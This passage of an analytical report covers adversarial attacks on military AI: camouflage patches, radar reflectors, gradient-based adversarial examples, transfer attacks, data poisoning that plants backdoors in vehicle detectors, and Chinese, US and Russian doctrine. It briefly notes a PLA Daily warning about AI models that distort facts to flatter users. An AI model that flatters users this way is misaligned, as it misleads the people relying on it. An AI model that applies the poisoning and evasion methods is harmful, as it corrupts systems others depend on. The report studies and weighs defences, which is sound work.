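Keeping everything secret saved only ten points. This weakens the case for relying on secrecy in place of robustness, although the test probably exaggerates the problem. The attacker could alter every pixel, and its substitute training pictures came from the same collection as the defender's, whereas a real enemy would have to gather its own. Even blurring the pictures made the attack slightly weaker.

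The attacker's control over the conditions mattered more. The team designed colourful patches with full knowledge of three detection models. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. They then printed the patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone in the desert. At about 100 feet, the patches made the software mistake the Jeep for two separate objects. Higher up, they stopped working because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. An enemy can paint its own vehicles but cannot choose the height or angle from which a drone films them. The researchers estimated that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work against surveillance from a realistic distance.

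They also argued that a moving vehicle could not stay hidden even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, because at 30 frames a second the patch would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the result in each frame is independent of the others, as they acknowledge in a note. But neighbouring frames show the vehicle from nearly the same angle, so failures would probably cluster, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds at a time.

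For imaging radar, the team simulated metal reflectors a foot wide on top of vehicles. The model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the model on examples with reflectors raised the score to 56. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which would attract attention the enemy wants to avoid.

In the voice tests, crude methods did more damage than a calculated attack. Software identified speakers correctly 82% of the time on clean recordings. The calculated attack reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers borrowed the calculated attack from work on a different task, transcribing speech.

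Zhang and colleagues concluded that calculated attacks meant to hide things pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because an enemy usually has cheaper and more effective options. They also recommended combining sensors, since a patch that fools a camera doesn't affect radar. But they warned against relying on a simple majority vote among the sensors. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, two of its three kinds of sensor had failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

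The study is reassuring about one method of attack, but not about the models' robustness. A foot-wide reflector and a little static seriously harmed the models' performance, and neither required any knowledge of the model. The tyres and stripes fit this pattern because they are cheap and require no calculation. The objection about distance is also weaker for small drones that fly low over a road, since the study's realistic scenario put the camera at 25,000 feet.

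### What secrecy may hide

An enemy may be saving its best tricks for the engagements that matter most, and New America lists a maxim to that effect from a 1981 CIA research project. The victim of a trick also has reason to keep quiet. Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not discuss specifics. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example", which suggests there are classified ones.

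Some victims may not know they were attacked. Zhang and colleagues argue that a calculated attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. But an attack that hides a vehicle triggers no alarm, and the defender may find it only by luck or by checking samples by hand.

Some attacks are easier to keep secret than others. Anyone can photograph a striped truck, as Russian bloggers did, but poisoned training data leave no such visible evidence. The public record therefore probably overrepresents paint and tyres relative to tampering. It gives no basis for estimating how much tampering there is, and there may be none.

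### How high is the attack rate?

To estimate *q*, the share of engagements in which the enemy attacks the AI system, an analyst would need to know how many engagements depended on a model and in how many of those the enemy tried to fool it. Neither figure is public for Ukraine. The best-documented number is the share of decoys in Russian raids, 35 or 40%, but it measures how often Russia tries to deceive radar and the people who read it, so using it as *q* would be a mistake.

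The true figure may still be low. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted in July that people still fly the drones on the battlefield, so a deceived model could decide few engagements on its own. In the earlier invented example, hardening was worthwhile above an attack rate of about 12%. We cannot tell from the evidence in Ukraine whether the attack rate there is above or below such a threshold.

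It does support the weaker claim that enemies start to attack AI once it begins to hurt them. Ukraine began using Hornets in the spring of 2026, and by the end of May Russia was painting its trucks. If drones choose more of their targets without a person watching, a disguise that fools only the machine will be more useful, and a low attack rate in 2026 will be a poor guide to the rate a few years later.

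## How do the United States, China and Russia plan to fight each other's AI?

China has published the most explicit plan for attacking an enemy's AI. The United States has published more about protecting its own, and Russian military authors have written little specific about either. These writings are not a reliable guide to what the three would do in a war, because armed forces keep their best methods secret and military newspapers print ideas that nobody has adopted. It therefore matters who wrote each plan and whether anyone has rehearsed or funded it.

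### China's plan to attack data, algorithms and computing power

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls its adoption of AI "intelligentization". RAND (2026) describes this as a top priority of Xi Jinping's and part of the PLA's effort to match or surpass the US military by mid-century. Some Chinese authors have also written about countering the enemy's AI. On 20 May 2025 the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, published "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare" by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. According to a summary by Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) in *PLA Watch #5*, Kang and Li reasoned that the United States will rely heavily on AI in future wars, so the PLA should prepare asymmetric ways to disrupt it.

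Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham described the plan more fully in *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, November 2025). The plan has three targets, and the PLA Daily argued that hitting all three at once is the most reliable method.

Attacks on data change what the enemy's sensors record or insert corrupted examples into its files. For example, coatings and emitters can give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another vehicle and imitate that vehicle's engine vibration.

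Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in the model. One proposal is to disrupt the "reward" signals that guide an AI system, so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. Most models receive rewards only during training, so this would work only against an enemy system that is still learning in the field or that scores its own plans as it operates.

Attacks on computing power can be physical, such as a missile strike on a data centre, or they can overload the enemy's processors. If the PLA floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, the enemy has to use its limited processing power to sort through it.

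The attacks may well work better together. An army that suspects a decoy can check with another sensor or run a slower, more careful analysis, but both take computing power, and noise would leave the army with less of it.

The three targets PLA authors name are data, algorithms and computing power, which are also a standard list of what AI needs. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* found that Chinese authors stress the same three when they explain what intelligent warfare needs, and Kunertova cites a 2020 American paper by Ben Buchanan for the same division.

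The plan also fits older Chinese doctrine. According to *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), the PLA already aims to paralyse an enemy's whole network of sensors and weapons by striking critical points such as command posts and radars, rather than to destroy all of its forces. Because data centres are also critical points, the plan extends what Chinese officers already do, which makes them more likely to take it seriously.

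### How much does a newspaper show?

The PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. According to the notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a translation of another PLA Daily article, most of the newspaper's readers are serving personnel, and editors check that its contents agree with military and party positions. An article in it on fighting enemy AI is therefore probably consistent with official policy, but doesn't necessarily state it.

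Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed about 370 Chinese articles on military theory from 2023, of which 132 mentioned intelligentization. Some authors expected AI to dominate battlefield decisions eventually, while others insisted that humans would remain in charge for the foreseeable future. Because these views conflict, the articles cannot all reflect what the PLA is planning.

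Official Chinese doctrine is more cautious than the newspaper. Puranen and Kukkola note that China's current military guidelines still describe war as "informatised", meaning dependent on sensors, networks and precision weapons, and that China had published no strategy devoted to military AI. *Defence Spending First Mentions "Intelligentization"* (Guo, 2026, in Chinese) reported that a military spokesman first named intelligentization as a spending priority in March 2026, and quoted an expert who said that the PLA had only just begun on it. Another PLA Daily article, summarised in Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*, argued that military theory has to keep changing through practical testing, which would make the plan of May 2025 only a proposal until it is tested.

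Defense One lists Chinese companies that sell equipment suitable for deceiving an enemy's AI, including inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and devices that generate false radar targets. Such sales material is weaker evidence of China's plans than it looks, because it doesn't show that the military bought the equipment, and an army would want inflatable radar vehicles even if its enemies had no AI.

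Some of these products threaten the defence of combining sensors, which RAND recommended in its 2022 study of calculated attacks. The Chinese firm Huaqin Technology markets camouflage that is supposed to hide a vehicle from radar, infrared and visual sensors at once. Chinascope's *People's Daily: AI Revolutionizes Electronic Warfare* describes AI-generated false targets that mislead an enemy's radar, communications and guidance systems at the same time.

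Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a vehicle 20% of the time. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If one disguise causes both failures, they can miss it together up to 20% of the time, and at that limit the second sensor adds nothing.

### The decoy guns at Zhurihe

An exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, resembled the plan in action. A PLA unit playing the enemy fired on the artillery of the other side, the Red Force, and the attack seemed to have succeeded. As the attackers began to move their guns to avoid return fire, the officers running the exercise stopped it and announced that the attackers had already lost more than half of their fire units. The Red commander later explained that he had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. According to Defense One, these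 fooled the attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and led the attackers to reveal their firing positions.

An accuracy score would understate this kind of damage because it counts missing a real gun and reporting a decoy as one error each. At Zhurihe, the attackers would have lost a chance to destroy a gun if the software had missed it, but reporting a decoy helped cause the loss of their own guns. Against such an opponent, it may be better to set the software to require more evidence before it reports a target, even though it will then miss more real ones.

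The exercise is weak evidence about AI, though. It is unclear from the account how much of the targeting the software did, and officers looking at the same sensor data might have fired at the same decoys. The PLA also ran both sides and judged their losses, so the neat lesson may partly reflect how the exercise was designed.

Other examples suggest that the PLA practises detecting deception as well as carrying it out. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment had its pilots distinguish real targets from fake ones in drills. A 2024 Chinese study proposed a way for underwater drones attacking a ship to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys.

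### Teaching officers to overrule the machine

Chinese authors have worried about the weaknesses of their own AI for years. An article in PLA Daily (2020) pointed out that breaking into a potential enemy's systems and damaging them is normal in war, and that algorithms built on large amounts of data are still fragile when somebody poisons the data. Takagi found similar concerns in the articles from 2023, which noted that an enemy's camouflage mixes false data with true and that it is hard to check which is which. Takagi's survey is good evidence against the suggestion by some American experts that Chinese theorists overlook such problems.

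In April 2025, according to Defense One, the PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and proposed teaching them when to trust an AI system and when to overrule it. Instructors would add enemy deception to simulations and run war games in which officers practise spotting bad advice. The instructors could then see when and why an officer overrode an algorithm that was wrong.

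This helps only if officers can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them good, and assume generously that rejecting a bad recommendation always leads to a good decision. An officer who rejects 30 recommendations, including 15 of the 20 bad ones, also rejects 15 good ones, so the number of good decisions stays at 80. An officer who rejects 30 at random will on average reject 24 good ones and 6 bad ones, which leaves 62 good decisions.

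Now suppose that enemy deception has reduced the system to 40 right recommendations out of 100. If the officer rejects 30 at random, the number of right decisions rises to 46. Even rejecting at random helps under heavy attack, but it does harm the rest of the time, and a good deception gives the officer no sign that the attack has started.

The PLA may not have enough officers who can do this well. Morris and colleagues describe a series of articles in which PLA Daily admitted to incompatible equipment, data that different units cannot share, and commanders with little understanding of data, some of whom rely too much on automated systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are better evidence than essays because they are a step towards spending money. They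 show that the PLA wants AI decision aids partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, but the same officers are supposed to catch the aids' mistakes.

Chinese publications recommend hardening China's own AI almost as readily as attacking the enemy's, and Chinese drills have practised both to some extent. Pressure to move quickly works against hardening. The 2020 article predicted that great powers would field AI whose robustness they could not guarantee, because none would dare to fall behind, and called this a prisoner's dilemma. Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a 2026 PLA Daily commentary responded to the American and Israeli campaign against Iran by urging the PLA to adopt AI faster.

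Takagi found that Chinese writers are also optimistic because they hope AI will create a new form of war in which many problems of conventional warfare no longer matter. They compare these problems to the horse manure that covered London's streets until cars replaced carriages. An officer who believes this has less reason to spend money on fixing the problems of today's systems.

The PLA Daily has also warned about AI models that alter facts to suit the user's biases, as Liu reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Such a model could give a commander bad advice even without enemy deception.

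### What the United States has written and planned

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, required testing to show that such weapons work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. This comes close to the argument from enemy deception, because it makes resistance to an adaptive enemy part of the standard for a working weapon. The directive also has more authority than a newspaper article, since it binds the people who develop and test weapons.

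Defense One cites the directive for a different reason, as a rule that keeps people in control. But the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which is looser because it does not require a person to approve each strike.

How demanding such a rule is depends on the threat model used in the tests. The directive also covers only weapons, while much military AI analyses data or advises commanders.

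Other American work on hardening includes research programmes at DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022), part of a series from the Army Cyber Institute, discusses reducing the vulnerabilities of military AI.

Public plans for attacking other countries' AI are harder to find. The C4ISRNET opinion piece *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) called on the United States to create a doctrine of AI countermeasures, which suggests that its author knew of no adequate one. It proposed polluting China's language models, exploiting the biases of China's leaders, attacking computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons, and using Conway's Law to find flaws.

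Conway's Law is the observation that an organisation's software tends to reproduce the organisation's structure. If two branches of an army rarely talk to each other, their programs will probably exchange data badly. An American planner looking for weaknesses in the PLA's software could start with the PLA's own complaints about data that units cannot share.

The US Army has gone further with deception in general. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reported in October that deception was emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. A concept of operations sets out how a force intends to fight, so it is better evidence of the Army's intentions than an essay would be, though it doesn't show that units have the drones or have trained with them. A drone that imitates a larger force could also fool a person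 with binoculars, so it would be worth having even against an enemy without AI.

Part of the contrast with China may come from what each country chooses to publish. The United States can publish a directive on testing, but it would surely keep secret a working method for fooling a Chinese targeting system. The public record is therefore not good evidence that the United States neglects attacks on enemy AI.

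The United States may not be hardening its AI in practice as much as its documents call for. Singer and Graham recommended giving the units that play the enemy in American exercises their own AI reconnaissance and deception equipment, and putting real and fake targets into every major exercise. This suggests that neither measure was already routine.

### Russian theory and Russian jamming

Little is documented about how Russia plans to fight enemy AI. Puranen and Kukkola studied articles on AI in Russian military and security journals from 2014 to October 2024 and identified seven shared assumptions about matters such as automated command, combat robots, information superiority and technological independence. None is a plan for attacking an enemy's models.

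The nearest Russian idea is asymmetry, which means looking for cheap and surprising ways to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, because Russia cannot easily match the West's spending. Puranen and Kukkola find this idea in Russian writing about AI, although the Russian writers don't often make the connection explicit. White stripes painted on a truck are a cheap, asymmetric countermeasure, though the soldiers who painted them may not have had the theory in mind.

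Russian authors also sound more confident about their own future systems than Chinese authors do. They predict that the most advanced combat robots will resist manipulation, and some claim that AI can make decisions from incomplete information in war. The Chinese articles in Takagi's survey treat incomplete and false data as a basic limitation of machine learning. The Chinese view is better supported, because crude methods easily upset the models in RAND's tests. The Russian prediction also doesn't show that anyone knows how to build robots that resist manipulation.

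Puranen and Kukkola warn that the theoretical debates in Russian journals do not fully match how the armed forces prepare for war. The defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in 2022, but through the 2010s and 2020s it kept planning for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence, even as some authors wrote about more futuristic warfare.

Russia's electronic warfare is much easier to observe. Its forces in Ukraine jam satellite navigation and radio links, and Kunertova expects such jamming to matter more as armies come to depend on digital systems. Jamming can deprive an AI system of some of its data and cut the connection between a drone and its operator, but it does not deceive the model. It also has a limited range, uses a lot of power and often requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's signals. It has little effect on a drone that steers by its own camera and doesn't communicate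 with anyone.

However, jamming and camouflage can reinforce each other. While the radio link works, a Ukrainian operator may notice a striped truck that the software has missed. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone relies on its own model, so the disguise only has to fool the model. It is unclear whether Russia combines the two on purpose. If it does, its practice is ahead of its published theory, and both are more advanced on attacking enemy AI than on hardening its own.

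### A NATO study that doubts the novelty

Kunertova's study, which the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, considers the three main targets in the PLA's plan, which are data, algorithms and computing power. It concludes that AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability and that the weakest part of a military AI system is the person using it. Data and algorithms are the next most vulnerable, and computing power is the least.

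The researchers interviewed experts and held a closed workshop in Washington. The participants thought an adversary would most likely try to:

- blind the sensors on reconnaissance platforms
- spread misinformation that an algorithm cannot fit into any pattern
- damage undersea cables
- spy on the suppliers' private laboratories

Of the four methods, only misinformation is a way to confuse a model. An enemy could use the other three against an army that had no AI.

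The human weaknesses in the study are familiar: deceptive messages written for a particular person, other kinds of manipulation, biased judgement, and the loss of skills as machines take over more tasks. If people really are the weakest part, a force could spend heavily on hardening its target detector and still lose to an enemy who tricks the operator into handing over a password.

But the ranking is a judgement by invited experts, not a measurement, and its categories overlap. When an officer accepts a recommendation that an enemy has corrupted, one analyst could classify it as a data failure and another as a human failure, and the PLA's training proposals are based on the assumption that it is both.

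The claim that these risks are not new depends on a comparison with existing cyber risks. Poisoning a data set or stealing a model does resemble ordinary hacking, since the attacker usually has to get into a network or a supplier. Painting a truck to fool a drone's camera does not resemble hacking, though it is not new either if camouflage counts as an old risk. Good computer security, the main safeguard in the study's most plausible scenario, will not prevent this kind of deception.

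Kunertova does expect the consequences to be different. Once commanders depend on AI, interference with it can affect their ability to see, decide and act. Complex systems also break down on their own, so it is hard to tell an enemy's interference from an accident. An army that mistakes poisoned data for a software fault may spend months repairing the software. Enemy deception pushes owners to make their AI robust only if they can trace failures to their source, so this difficulty weakens that pressure.

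The study recommends training people, keeping rehearsed backup systems for passing on information, and hiding the inner workings of sensitive AI from adversaries. Secrecy seems the least reliable of these, since it helped little in RAND's small test.

Kunertova also points out that physical shielding makes a machine heavier and more expensive and reduces its endurance, while the trend in warfare is towards cheaper weapons. Accuracy figures don't include these drawbacks. If shielding doubled the price of a drone, the same budget would buy half as many, so each would have to accomplish twice as much to justify the shielding.

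## Why is a perception model easier to fool than to defend?

A perception model turns sensor data into answers such as "tank" or "fishing boat". An attacker needs only one input that produces a wrong answer, while an army defending the model has to make it answer correctly on every input the attacker could choose. This gives the attacker a large advantage on a computer, but a smaller one on a battlefield, where the attacker has to make the deception out of paint, metal or heat and does not control the camera.

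### One wrong input is enough

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual definition. Let *x* be a picture whose correct class is *y*. The attacker looks for a set of changes *δ*, one for each number in the picture, such that

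predicted class of (*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, while |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

The limit *ε* keeps the change to each colour value in a picture small. The standard test pictures have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. On a scale from 0 to 255, the usual limit is 8, and people often cannot see changes that small.

Random changes of this size seldom work, so attackers use the model's gradient. For each of the 3,072 numbers, the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease would make the right answer less likely, and how strong the effect would be. The attacker moves every number a little in the direction that makes the right answer less likely, trims any change that exceeds the limit, recalculates the gradient for the altered picture and repeats. The calculation is much the same as in training, except that the attacker adjusts the picture to increase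 errors instead of adjusting the model to reduce them.

Tiny changes are enough to fool the model because there are so many of them. Suppose the model scores "truck" 5 points above every other class, and each change reduces that lead by only 0.002 points. Together, all 3,072 changes reduce it by about 6 points, so another class now scores higher than "truck".

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and that no change within the limit can make it misclassify. Nobody can measure this directly because each picture has too many altered versions to check. With a limit of 8, each number in a picture can take 17 values, so the count of altered versions is 3,780 digits long. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed on some of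 those pictures. One ordinary network in Salvatore and colleagues' study had a clean accuracy of about 95% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

### Why a wrong answer is always close by

Salvatore and colleagues think attacks succeed so easily because each of a network's classes fills almost the whole space of possible pictures. They explored a class such as "cat" by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network classified the picture as a cat with more than 90% confidence. Most of the resulting pictures still looked like noise to a person.

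They then measured how many independent directions these pictures vary in, using the participation ratio:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If a set varies equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1² + 1²) = 2. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the ordinary network's classes, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Another method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's summary mixes the two methods by comparing 3,060 with 20, but the gap is very large by either method.

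A class that extends in more directions is closer to everything else. In a simplified model with *D* directions, the average squared distance from a random picture to a large class that extends in *d* of them is about (*D* − *d*)/6. If *d* is 20, this is 509, nearly the same as between two random pictures. If *d* is 3,060, it is 2. In the researchers' simulation, the distance fell only from about 500 to about 50, because the simulated class was not large enough to reach every picture.

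But an attacker cannot reach even 50, because changing all 3,072 numbers by the full limit produces a squared distance of only about 3. The simplified model therefore explains why a class with more dimensions is closer, but not why attacks this small succeed. Measurements on real networks fit the theory better, since the distance fell towards zero as the number of dimensions rose.

The theory also predicts that more robust networks will have classes with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, none of which had been trained to reduce the number. The most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions per class. In one with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had between 80 and 140, and some of the pictures generated there, but nowhere else, looked like a deer, a dog or a horse. The problem also occurs with larger pictures, where an ordinary network's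 classes took up more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave a similar result for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

This evidence is a correlation, and dimension cannot fully explain why models are easy to fool. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had classes with roughly 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions, so it had become much more robust while what it classified as a dog remained almost as strange as before. Under a rival theory, models rely on faint patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see, a subtler version of the snow behind the wolves. Salvatore and colleagues object that this would not explain why whole classes shrink in robust networks, but both theories could be partly right, and researchers have not agreed on one. The study doesn't provide a method for building a classifier that perceives as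 people do.

### What survives outdoors

An enemy who cannot break into the camera has to change the scene in front of it. The change can be large and obvious if no person is watching, but it has to keep working as distance, angle and weather vary.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs to work within three limits: a printer cannot reproduce every colour, a roof has limited flat space, and a camera high above blurs fine detail. In their set-up, one image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a two-metre decal was only about 36 pixels wide. Restricting the design to colours that their printer could produce weakened the attack on some models and strengthened it on others.

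Against object detectors, the designed decals hardly worked even in simulation. They did at most 2.6 percentage points better than control decals of the same size, so most of the apparent success came from sticking anything on the roof. The researchers detected no effect when they printed the decals and photographed them, but the trial was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%.

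Simulation can also lead an attacker to choose the wrong design. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a detector they had full knowledge of. Strips laid around a car worked best in simulation, but a patch on the roof did better outdoors because it stayed in view. Simulating weather while designing the patches did not reliably improve them.

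Other results favour the attacker. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage over a whole vehicle succeeded in about 66 to 73% of physical tests, against several families of models and from various angles and distances. The vehicle was a 1:18 scale model wrapped in printed film, which is much easier to cover neatly than a muddy lorry. Covering the whole vehicle does seem to matter. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found in simulation that a camera at a low angle could still recognise a camouflaged vehicle by parts such as its bare tyres. The Russian crews who also painted stripes on their trucks' wheels were covering up that clue, though perhaps not deliberately.

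Paint does little to change a vehicle's heat, so to fool a thermal camera, a dummy tank has to be warm where a real one is, both in the sun and at night. Zhang and colleagues noted that a transmitter could insert false objects into a radar image and fool human analysts as well as software. An enemy who can do that has no reason to use a trick that fools only AI. Because good decoys fool people too, they would also fool a classifier that perceived exactly as people do.

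### Attacking a model without having it

An attacker can design a gradient attack without a copy of the target model, because attacks designed on a substitute model, or surrogate, often work on the target too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) examines a version in which the attacker never queries the target, so the defender gets no warning.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites evidence that models with related designs are vulnerable to similar changes. Military developers increasingly start from public data and ready-made models, according to *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025). This makes their models more similar to ones an attacker can obtain. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 hardened models and found that a surrogate's robustness was not a significant factor in how well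 attacks transferred, so the attacker does not need an especially robust surrogate.

Estimates vary widely on how much an attacker loses without access to the model. In RAND's test on small images, the loss was only ten points. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite a more realistic evaluation in which attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge. The difficulty may also depend on the attacker's aim. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) separates untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which must produce a particular one. Hiding a tank requires only an untargeted attack, while passing it off as an ambulance requires a targeted one.

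### What helps the defender in war

An enemy in war usually doesn't know exactly which model it faces and has few chances to experiment. Some defenses that exploit this secrecy reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried keeping spare models in reserve, to swap in if an enemy stole the one in use. This required dividing the training data among three models. When attacked by someone without access to it, each model scored only 10 to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way made attacks much less effective but lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 points.

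Running the same picture through models at several scales looks more promising, because a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. Software can also combine evidence over time. In the 5.6 seconds before Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time threw away the record of her movement. Uber later altered the software to keep the record when the label changes, and American accident investigators reported that this would have prevented the collision. The crash was an accident, but an enemy could exploit the same flaw by painting a truck so that its label switches between "truck" and "building".

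People can notice what software misses, but they tire and get distracted. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, cites a simulated security-camera watch in which two-thirds of the operators missed a conspicuous event in the area they were paying attention to. Experienced staff did no better than novices.

### Does the boat move like what it appears to be?

Reifschneider studied how a port could use radar to check its cameras. The threat is an uncrewed boat carrying explosives. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used converted fishing boats for such attacks, and some attack boats have carried dummies made to look like a crew.

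Reifschneider first simulated patches on the boats' hulls. The patches hid the boat in 18 to 29% of attempts when the attacker knew the camera's model or its general family, and in 5 to 8% when the model had an unfamiliar design. None of the 420 attempts made the software label an attack boat as harmless. This matters because radar still detects a boat that the camera misses, and a radar track without a matching camera detection can trigger an alarm. A patch that hides a boat from the camera may therefore reveal it to a port that has both sensors.

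A good physical disguise is more dangerous. The camera and the radar both detect a boat, the camera labels it a pleasure craft, and nothing seems wrong. The port can still check whether the boat moves like a pleasure craft. Reifschneider's system raises an alarm if the boat exceeds a speed limit for its apparent class or closes on the port too fast. The limits for pleasure craft were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. Reifschneider set them using a week of American ship-tracking data, aiming for false alarms on about 5% of harmless approaches.

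No recordings of real attacks were publicly available, so Reifschneider took recorded approaches by harmless boats and replaced the last part with a simulated attack. The table gives the share of attacks that each check caught when a supposed pleasure craft began its run within four nautical miles.

| Simulated attack | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight in at 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
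| Straight in at 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Straight in at 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
| 20 knots, 60° off the direct line | 11% | 27% |
| 30 knots, 70° off the direct line | 99% | 27% |

The low figures mostly reflect false alarms that the harmless part of the track would have caused anyway. Geometry explains the pattern in the rest. A boat's closing rate is its speed multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the direct line, so a boat doing 20 knots at 60° closes at only 10 knots and stays under the closing-rate limit. At 30 knots and 70°, it still closes at about 10 knots but breaks the speed limit.

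To stay under both limits, the attacker has to approach slowly. From six nautical miles, this takes at least 31 minutes, compared with about 11 minutes for a direct approach at 30 knots, and a patrol boat could use the extra time to investigate. The attacker can also approach at an angle and turn towards the port only in the last mile. The checks caught 92% of these attacks, but typically gave half a minute's warning.

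Together, the checks gave false alarms on 4.9% of all harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. If 250 pleasure boats approached a harbour on a summer day, the staff would face about 31 false alarms. The study used no radar data or real attack boats, and it assumed that the software always matches a radar track to the right boat on camera.

The camera's label mattered less than the idea behind the system suggests. When Reifschneider applied the same closing-rate limit to every class, the check caught only three to five percentage points fewer of the 15- and 20-knot attacks by supposed pleasure craft. Most of the protection came from measuring how fast something was approaching, which a disguise doesn't change.

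### Poisoned training pictures

An enemy might also corrupt the model before anyone uses it. Liezenga and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested this on detectors for civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of their 1,456 pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". This was meant to create a backdoor that would make the detector report a military truck wherever the patch appeared.

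The attack worked poorly unless much of the training data was poisoned. With 20% of the pictures poisoned, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 30%, it succeeded 17 to 39% of the time, depending on the model and the size of the patch, and with 40% it reached 52%. By then the detector's general performance score had dropped from about 95 to between 62 and 77 out of 100, which any competent test would reveal. The detector also made many of the same mistakes on pictures without the patch, so the wrong labels may have caused more of the errors than the backdoor did. An enemy would have to corrupt 2 million frames to poison 40% of a collection as large as Avengers Labs, which has 5 million.

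The researchers also built AutoDetect, a program that searches training data for patches. It compresses and rebuilds each picture, then looks for areas that come out badly, since a program trained on ordinary photographs is bad at rebuilding strange patterns. Given one poisoned and one clean picture of military vehicles, each 320 pixels wide, it rated the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time when the patch was 25 pixels wide. It barely detected patches 10 pixels wide, the size used in the most successful attack at 30% poisoning.

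The researchers worry more about subtler methods. Attackers have used faint changes against models that classify whole pictures, and these changes leave the labels correct and require much less poisoned data. If someone adapts these methods to object detectors, checking the labels or searching for patches probably won't reveal them.

### Can system design replace a robust model?

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should leave their models unhardened and protect the system around them, because attacks are rare, hardening is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and cheaper measures can often prevent the same harm. For example, fraudsters fooled a Chinese tax office's face recognition with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million. A fingerprint check or registration in person would have made this much harder without any change to the model.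 They suggest digitally signing each picture and its label to guard against poisoning, which would reveal later tampering but not a picture that was corrupt when it arrived. They also recommend regular retraining, so that attacks go out of date, and manual checks of random samples.

Later work partly supports them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that ordinary hacking is often more practical than a calculated attack on the model, if the attacker can get into the network. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

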